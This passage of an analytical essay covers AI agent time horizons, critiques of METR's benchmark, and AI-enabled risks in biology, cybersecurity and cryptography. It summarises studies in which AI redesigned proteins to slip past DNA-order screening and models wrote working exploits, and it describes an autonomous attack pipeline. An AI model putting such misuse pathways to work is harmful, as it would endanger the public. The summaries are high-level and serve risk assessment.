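METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a 16-hour horizon describe how hard the task is, not how long the agent works, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new fault.

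GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks near its horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chances varied by task. It always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps only with some tasks.

The professionals in METR's comparison are skilled but new to the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of jobs from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor 16 hours might therefore take a maintainer about one to three hours.

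The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as scarce resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier half of the tasks and the tidier half.

### From two seconds to a working week

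| Model | Year | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. Growth has since sped up. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in early March that the forecast already felt much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

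By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

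A 40-hour week is at the top of Cotra's range. It is also well ahead of the trend in the original paper, which projected that AI systems would reach tasks of a working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, or a little over seven months at the present rate.

### How far to trust the trend

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that people should disregard the chart altogether. Witkin objects most strongly to METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. METR had only about three successful timings per task, mostly from people found through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, so slow workers earned more, although there were bonuses for success and speed. On short tasks, many spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.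 Witkin also points out that about a third of the tasks in METR's largest collection have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

The usual defence is that such errors move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. This is a strong reply if the errors are similar across tasks. The line rises from 2 seconds to 40 hours, a 72,000-fold increase, while even an 18-fold error in the human times would equal only about four doublings, or 15 months at the current rate. Witkin answers that the errors may be uneven. If specialists would finish the long tasks far faster than METR's contractors did, but the short ones only a little faster, the true growth is slower than the chart suggests.

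*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, tested part of this by treating the human times as uncertain estimates instead of known quantities. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, since a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who failed, whom METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which suggests that not all the errors make AI look more capable than it is. But ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, so Witkin's point about uneven errors is still unresolved.

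William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. It found a different kind of unevenness, in that tasks hardly become harder between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. This means some of the past growth was easier to achieve than it looked. But the gains since 2025 are all above 30 minutes, so the small rise in difficulty below that length cannot explain them.

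Given these criticisms, "a working week" could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Even so, agents are unlikely to have stopped improving at long software tasks.

### Work that nobody can mark automatically

The ARC Prize Foundation's point about answers that a program can check also applies to agents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

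METR's November update therefore included tasks that need judgment. One was to design a new test of AI abilities, which METR's researchers then scored. Another was to score philosophical arguments, which the models did less well than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and Faisal's article states that no model met the standard.

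METR's own rating, which Newsroom America quotes, is more favorable. It puts newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 at "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so it is too strong to say that no model cleared it. The same staff may have given both verdicts because a design can be barely acceptable and still be one that no researcher would choose to run. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. People have to do the scoring, and there is no measure equivalent to hours to plot.

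### Results from inside companies

Records of real work avoid some of the problems of a test, because the people who assign the work need the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March.

Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on the training of new models, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Researchers still use the agents despite these failures, and the heaviest users spend as much as $23,000 a day.

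The success rate doubled in seven months, which is a large gain, but the figures don't come from a controlled experiment. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. They may avoid tasks that agents usually fail, which would raise the success rate, or assign harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would lower it.

Epoch AI ran a more controlled test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). It gave six models tasks that its employees do and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

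The models' mistakes were mostly ones of judgment. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. That is a serious weakness in an agent working alone, because it has no reason to improve a draft it cannot recognize as poor.

### Why the benchmark and the office disagree

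Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data of this kind discredit the forecasts built on METR's chart. He compares 80 percent horizons from company and benchmark figures. The company figures come from OpenAI's and Google's reports on their own use of AI. For the benchmark figures, Naam estimates each model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

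For the same models, the benchmark estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the leading models on 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80 percent horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening. He attributes the gap to task selection, since benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark and real work is messier.

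Naam lists three replies from critics. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. Epoch's own test gives this some support, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index but were 17 points apart on real work. Another reply is that Anthropic, which makes Claude, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The 17-point gap is also consistent with this. But Anthropic has not published comparable data, as Naam complains, and even Claude Fable 5.2 missed the employee standard.

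The remaining reply is that some of the tasks may be impossible. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, and nobody could complete 15 percent of its tasks, whatever their length, because a file is missing or the idea behind the experiment is wrong. To succeed at 80 percent of all its tasks, the agent would have to succeed at 94 percent of the possible ones. Its 80 percent horizon would fall from 3.2 hours to about 39 minutes, while its 50 percent horizon would fall only to about 10.6 hours. If 20 percent of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80 percent horizon. A low 80 percent horizon can therefore result as much from the tasks people assign as from the agent's lack of skill.

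The gap is also smaller at 50 percent, where it may depend largely on whose working time is used to measure task length. OpenAI's 46 percent success rate implies an internal 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours, about an eighteenth of METR's figure of a working week. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI measures its tasks by the time of researchers who already know the project, that difference could explain much of the gap, possibly nearly all of it.

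The same data also cast some doubt on Naam's claim about slow growth. With the slope from the worked example, a rise from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of fixed length is equivalent to the horizon doubling about every four months, close to METR's rate. This estimate is rough because the slope inside OpenAI may differ and the mix of tasks may have changed. Both findings could still be true if agents are improving quickly at tasks they sometimes fail but becoming dependable slowly.

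Naam is right that a manager who hears that AI can do a week's work and expects a finished project by Friday will usually be disappointed. His argument is weaker when he treats the benchmark as wrong, because METR says that its figures describe well-defined tasks that AI completes about half the time, and that it measures their length by how long they would take a person new to the work.

### Which parts of general agency exist

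Present agents can plan and carry out long pieces of software work when the goal is clear, and they correct many of their own mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts by two older models. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1, a model from 2024, did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures. Since then, models have gone from completing tasks of less than two hours to completing tasks of about a week. They could hardly have done this if they still gave up or repeated failed actions so often.

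Present systems are only partly able to work in many kinds of environment. METR found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent that can do a week's work in one occupation may manage only a few minutes' work in another. Agents' judgment is also limited, as the tests at METR and Epoch show, and so is their reliability.

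The clearest gap is persistence over months. No task in these tests resembles running a shop for a year. GPT-5 could not have done such a job because it lacked long-term memory. Newer models can keep notes, but a week-long task with a fixed goal is a poor test of whether notes are enough.

Agents also work on goals that people give them. In its earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This is weaker evidence than it seems that agents can't make those decisions, because a company might keep them for its staff even if its agents could make them.

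The first premise of the argument for waiting is therefore more accurate about agency than about breadth. Present systems lack general agency, but they can act on their own well enough to do days of skilled work in software, including cybersecurity, which is one of the fields METR tests. How much their unreliability limits the danger depends on who is using them. A company that wants an agent to run its accounts needs one that almost never fails, but an attacker trying to break into a computer network can run the same agent many times and needs only one attempt to succeed, as long as the failures go unnoticed.

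## Dangers from combining AI with biology and computer security

AI can pose grave dangers without general agency, contrary to the second premise of the argument for waiting. Loss of control does require general agency, but a person who misuses a system supplies the goals and persistence, so the system only has to be good at what that person cannot do.

### Why the strongest ability matters more than the average

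Averages describe how a system would do alone. The system in the earlier example scores 90 on seven abilities and 10 on the other three, so its harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply, is about 26. If it works with a person who scores 50 on everything, and whichever of the two is better handles each ability, the pair scores 90 on seven abilities and 50 on three. The pair's harmonic mean is then 10 ÷ (7/90 + 3/50), or about 73, compared with 50 for the person alone. This is a high estimate for the pair, since it assumes that the person can recognise good advice and carry it out.

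A planned catastrophe also takes several steps, all of which have to succeed. Suppose there are five, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance at each of four but only a 2 percent chance at the fifth, which needs an expert. If the steps are independent, the plan has a 1.3 percent chance of succeeding (0.9⁴ × 0.02). An AI system that raised the chance at the hard step to 50 percent would raise the plan's chance to 33 percent, even if it were useless for everything else. A system that made the four easy steps certain but didn't help with the hard one would raise the plan's chance only to 2 percent. By this calculation, a narrow system with the right skill is far more dangerous than a broad one without it.

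The same arithmetic supports the sceptic's case if another step is also hard. Suppose the attacker also has a 2 percent chance of obtaining a controlled material. The AI system still makes the plan 25 times as likely to succeed, but the chance of success rises only from 0.03 percent to 0.7 percent. Much of the dispute about AI and weapons is over how many hard steps remain after AI makes one easier.

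### Joy, Roco and Bainbridge on converging fields

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised an early version of this worry in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, his April 2000 essay in Wired. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, but Joy thought small groups could misuse genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with knowledge alone. He also feared that the products of these technologies might copy themselves, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

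Two years later, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report sponsored by the US National Science Foundation that was hopeful about a similar trend. It predicted that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would merge and make people healthier and more capable. Applied to AI, *convergence* means combining AI with another field so that progress in one lets people do more in the other.

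Joy also worried about intelligent robots, but the claim about small groups does not depend on them. It can be checked one field at a time by asking whether knowledge alone is enough. So far it has not been enough in biology and chemistry, but it nearly is in computer security.

### Biology and chemistry

To cause mass harm with a disease or a poison, someone has to form the intention, make a plan, obtain equipment and materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the result, all without the authorities noticing. AI mainly affects the planning and the laboratory work. General-purpose models can explain procedures and help find out why an experiment failed, as Bengio and colleagues describe, and specialised models can design new molecules. Some of the experts they cite think the remaining barriers, such as getting regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures, would still stop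 most novices.

A well-known demonstration that a narrow system can be dangerous came from drug discovery. Fabio Urbina and colleagues worked with a program that proposed new medicines while avoiding toxic ones, and that could not do tasks unrelated to chemistry. For a Swiss conference on the security implications of new science, they set it to favor toxic molecules instead. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) reports that in less than six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including known nerve agents.

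The researchers made none of the molecules, so their toxicity was only predicted, and some may be unstable or impossible to make. Design was probably not the hard step, since known nerve agents are already deadly enough for an attack, and making one still requires controlled ingredients and a skilled chemist. The study is good evidence that a narrow system can have a dangerous ability, but weaker evidence that the lack of this ability was holding attackers back.

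AI can also weaken the controls on materials. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants. Four screening programs missed many of them. The software's makers then improved it, and it caught on average about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful. Most of the repair came before publication, which people who think institutions can keep up will cite in their favor, but this happened only because the people who found the gap wanted to close it.

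Specialised design tools have kept improving. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers used one to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. They also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. General-purpose agents can now operate such tools for users who could not do so themselves. This is a direct form of convergence, because a chatbot's broad competence makes a narrow tool's strongest ability available to more people. It is unclear how much this adds to the danger, since hardly anybody has measured it.

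### What novices achieved in a real laboratory

Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better a person can do a task with an AI system than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public test of uplift in a biology laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

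| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing human cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The top row shows the main result, which is four people against five. Only the gap among regular attenders was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further before they failed, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

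The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit for novices on a typical task, but not a moderate one. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. Both forecasts were too high, which suggests that people who judge the danger from written knowledge underestimate how hard laboratory work is.

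The models in the trial included OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94 percent of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology procedures. Novices got much less help from it than one would expect from that score. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and beginners could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what a healthy dish of cells looks like and how to hold the instruments. The pair in the calculation above scored 73 only because the person knew when to rely on the system, which the novices in the trial often did not know.

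The trial included no trained biologists, who would have been better placed to spot the errors. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or lets novices do what they otherwise could not. If it mainly helps experts, a trial with students provides little evidence about the more dangerous case, although few trained people want to cause mass harm.

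The trial also left out two of the barriers. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory to order from, whereas a real attacker would have to build a laboratory and buy the materials without attracting attention. On the other hand, the models are now old. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial, and developers have released several generations since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

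### How developers have judged their models

AI companies have to decide what to do before such evidence exists. Several use a *capability threshold*, a level of measured ability that triggers a safeguard agreed on beforehand. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protection against biological or chemical misuse. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning version had "high" capability in this area, but treated it as if it did as a precaution. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning alert.

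Hong and colleagues' trial also included Claude Opus 4 series models with their filters off, and these models did not help novices finish the core tasks. Anthropic may have been too cautious, but Bengio and colleagues also describe an uplift study in which models without safeguards helped substantially with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Both results can be right if models help more with planning than with lab work.

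Developers have since become more certain about the lower of their thresholds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. No published trial like Hong and colleagues' has tested these models in a laboratory. The evidence that novices get little practical help therefore comes from mid-2025 models, while the judgments that current models are more dangerous come from their developers.

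### Computer security has fewer hard steps

A hacker needs only a computer and an internet connection, and no supplier screens orders for these. A hacker loses little from a failed attempt, and a program that works once will usually work on every machine with the same flaw. The main constraints are knowledge and time, and AI reduces how much of each a hacker needs.

The evidence has changed quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. They attributed this to systems losing track of what they had done and failing to recover from simple errors, weaknesses that also appear in tests of agency. People therefore still had to break an attack into parts. In one case from November 2025, an attacker automated 80 to 90 percent of the effort and made only the critical decisions.

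Anthropic's security researchers reported in April that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in a system famous for its security. When professionals checked 198 of the model's reports by hand, they gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases.

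An attacker who finds a flaw must still write a program that exploits it. The earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 did this twice in several hundred attempts on flaws that the maker of the Firefox browser had already fixed. Mythos Preview did it 181 times. Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack program the next morning. Hong and colleagues looked for this kind of uplift for beginners in biology and did not find it. The results probably differ because a computer can test whether an attack program works, so the user does not have to judge.

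Carlini and colleagues did not train the model specifically for this ability, which they attribute to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, it may be hard to keep the useful abilities of general-purpose AI and leave out the dangerous ones. Their explanation also qualifies the argument from strongest ability, because although the danger comes from one strong skill, developers may have reached that skill by making the system better at many things.

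### What attackers did with it

On 16 November, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a break-in with no human involved at any stage, in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that studies security updates to widely used software, infers what flaw each update repairs, then writes an attack and carries it out. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the stolen data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

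The system is autonomous but far from general. People built it and gave it one kind of job, which it repeats. Such an agent does not need to remember what happened last month or decide what is worth doing, so most of current AI's limitations do not hold it back.

Most attackers still use AI as an assistant. By 17 November, the tracking project *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had collected 289 published reports of attacks with stated or suspected AI use.

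| Role of AI in the attack | Reports since 2023 |
|---|---|
| Assisted a human | 197 |
| Semi-autonomous | 67 |
| Ran on its own | 25 |

The project counted 80 such reports for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to that date. Because it counts reports rather than attacks, growing press interest could explain some of the rise, and the compilers consider the use of AI confirmed in only about half of the cases. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents in late November, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers. In India, AI-assisted attackers triggered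 unauthorised payments at financial firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

None of this is a catastrophe, and the Swiss attacks caused no major disruption. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC also played down the novelty. It found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, such as missing passwords, and that their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. That seems to conflict with a September warning from Google, summarised by Townsend (2026) in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The two are compatible if AI has mainly added speed and scale, because attackers who can quickly try many more targets are more dangerous even if they only get into the poorly protected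 ones.

Scale alone could make the harm grave, depending on the targets. Thousands of small break-ins at unrelated companies would add up to an expensive crime wave, but the same number in one week at hospitals or power grid operators could kill people. A small group could plan such an attack and leave the break-ins to AI agents, so it would not require AI with general agency. But attackers may struggle to get from an office computer to control of a power station, which often has separate and unusual equipment. No public case shows AI doing this at scale.

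### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

A flaw in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, could affect almost everyone, not just the users of one program. Much of cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but seem infeasible to reverse. For example, any computer can multiply two very large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. Mathematicians have not proved that such a method is impossible, so in principle one clever idea could break this protection.

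Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods.

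In February, Bengio and colleagues had listed breaking encryption among the tasks AI systems could not do, because it takes precise numerical reasoning. The announcement does not contradict them outright, since a weakness can fall well short of a practical attack. But ten months later, it was no longer safe to assume that AI systems lacked this ability.

Three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography "immediately". These newer methods should withstand quantum computers, and because they use different mathematics, they do not share the weaknesses. The advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. New encryption can't protect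 messages they have already copied. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that British officials also confirmed a new discovery and saw no immediate threat, but that researchers expect attacks to improve.

This fits the second premise worst of all the evidence from 2026. Mathematics is among the things current models do best, and finding a weakness in a cipher doesn't require physical skill or months of sustained work in the outside world. Someone who has the method may not need an AI system to use it, and an intelligence service or a criminal group could supply everything else. It is still uncertain how serious the harm could become, because outsiders cannot assess the weaknesses while the companies keep them secret. So far nobody has reported an attack that uses them.

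### Whether defenders gain as much

The people who found these weaknesses wanted to protect the systems, and they had the models first. For software, Carlini and colleagues expect this advantage to last in the long run. They compare AI to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers helped attackers, as security experts had feared, but they have since become a standard tool of defence. A developer with a strong model could likewise remove flaws before releasing a program, leaving fewer for attackers to find.

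Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by at first limiting Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers. It committed $100 million in usage credits to the programme. The head start was probably short. In June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, expected comparable hacking abilities to be widely available within the year. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote in a statement quoted by CyberScoop.

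Flaws take longer to fix than to find. When Carlini and colleagues published their tests, the software's makers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws the model had found, partly because people had to check each report before sending it on. An update that fixes a flaw can also help attackers for a while, leaving owners who install it late worse off than before it came out. The Russian-speaking hackers' system, for example, identified flaws from the updates that fixed them.

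Unreliable agents also hold back defenders more than attackers, since a hospital, for example, cannot let one experiment with its patient records. Bengio and colleagues note that defenders in critical sectors lack standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, while attackers don't need such checks. The NCSC likewise warns in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI as attackers do.

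Google's counts are consistent with an advantage for attackers during this period. Otto reports that in August 2026 the company recorded 22 cases of hackers exploiting flaws unknown to the software's makers, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Better detection may account for some of the increase. Some of the new activity is also incompetent. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most did not work.

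In cryptography, defenders are better prepared than they might have been. The US government's standards agency began searching for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024, although nobody had built a quantum computer powerful enough to break the older methods. That work now protects against a danger its designers did not have in mind. Organisations still have to install the new methods everywhere, which is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years moving their own systems to the new methods, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

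Defence against a disease is slower still, because the human body can't be patched like software. Bengio and colleagues list measures that would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks, such as better surveillance, antivirals that work against many viruses, and less spread of infection indoors. AI may speed up the search for drugs and vaccines, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver vaccines, and install new ventilation in buildings.

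## Whether dangers appear gradually or suddenly as capability grows

The third premise of the argument for waiting is that nobody can know what form the grave dangers will take until more general systems exist. Whether that is true depends on how abilities grow. If they grow gradually, a weak system poses a weak form of the danger, which researchers can study before a stronger system arrives. If they appear suddenly, tests of today's models may reveal nothing about what next year's can do. Sudden growth would support this premise, but it would not help the argument as a whole, because it would undermine the claim that people will learn about the dangers in time to correct course.

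### What developers can forecast

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Developers measure its prediction error with a number called the *loss*. For each token, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, then average the results. A probability of 25 percent gives a loss of 1.39, 50 percent gives 0.69, and 100 percent gives zero.

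The loss falls predictably as models get larger. A simple *scaling law* has this form:

L = (N ÷ c)^α

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), and c and α are constants that researchers fit to data, where α is negative. If α were −0.1, multiplying the number of parameters by ten would reduce the loss to 79 percent of its original value, and multiplying it by a hundred would reduce it to 63 percent. Similar laws apply to the amount of training data and computation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. A company can therefore train a few small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

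The curve does not show which abilities will come with a given loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for using loss as a shared measure of progress and gives the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. According to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the essay, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, Pachocki matched levels of loss with the abilities that appeared at those levels.

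| Loss | New ability |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | Major advances in computer security and higher mathematics |
| about 0.76 | Solving long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects more abilities in the lowest range, including some that no current test could measure, but can't name them. The other rows describe existing models. The number 0.76 doesn't indicate mathematical ability, and someone who had forecast it exactly in 2023 would still have had to guess what the model could do.

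Even the loss can surprise people who predict it by extrapolating from past years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. This doesn't refute the scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a model and its training, not to dates. But a government that relied on the old trend would have expected years of preparation that it does not have.

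The loss also misses part of what makes a model capable. It describes a model after pretraining, the stage of learning to predict text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Ivanov estimates the size of this effect for downloadable models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose about half as fast over time as the best scores did, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. This may not hold for the leading private models, but a forecast based only on loss would probably miss much of their progress too.

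### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. They list dozens of such abilities and warn that risks could emerge in the same way.

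One of its examples shows how easily people can misread a failure. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected a flaw in the design and suggested a different one. But when Google later enlarged a model with much the same design to 540 billion parameters, it did better than guessing, so the earlier limit was size. A list of things language models can't do yet is therefore weak evidence for LeCun's view that they are a dead end, though he may still be right.

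*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task takes ten independent steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
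|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A researcher who gives 100 such tasks to a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.50 will probably see no successes and conclude that the model lacks the ability. A year later, a model that succeeds a third of the time may surprise the same researcher. Someone who counted correct steps would have seen accuracy climb from 0.50 to 0.90 and might have expected the result.

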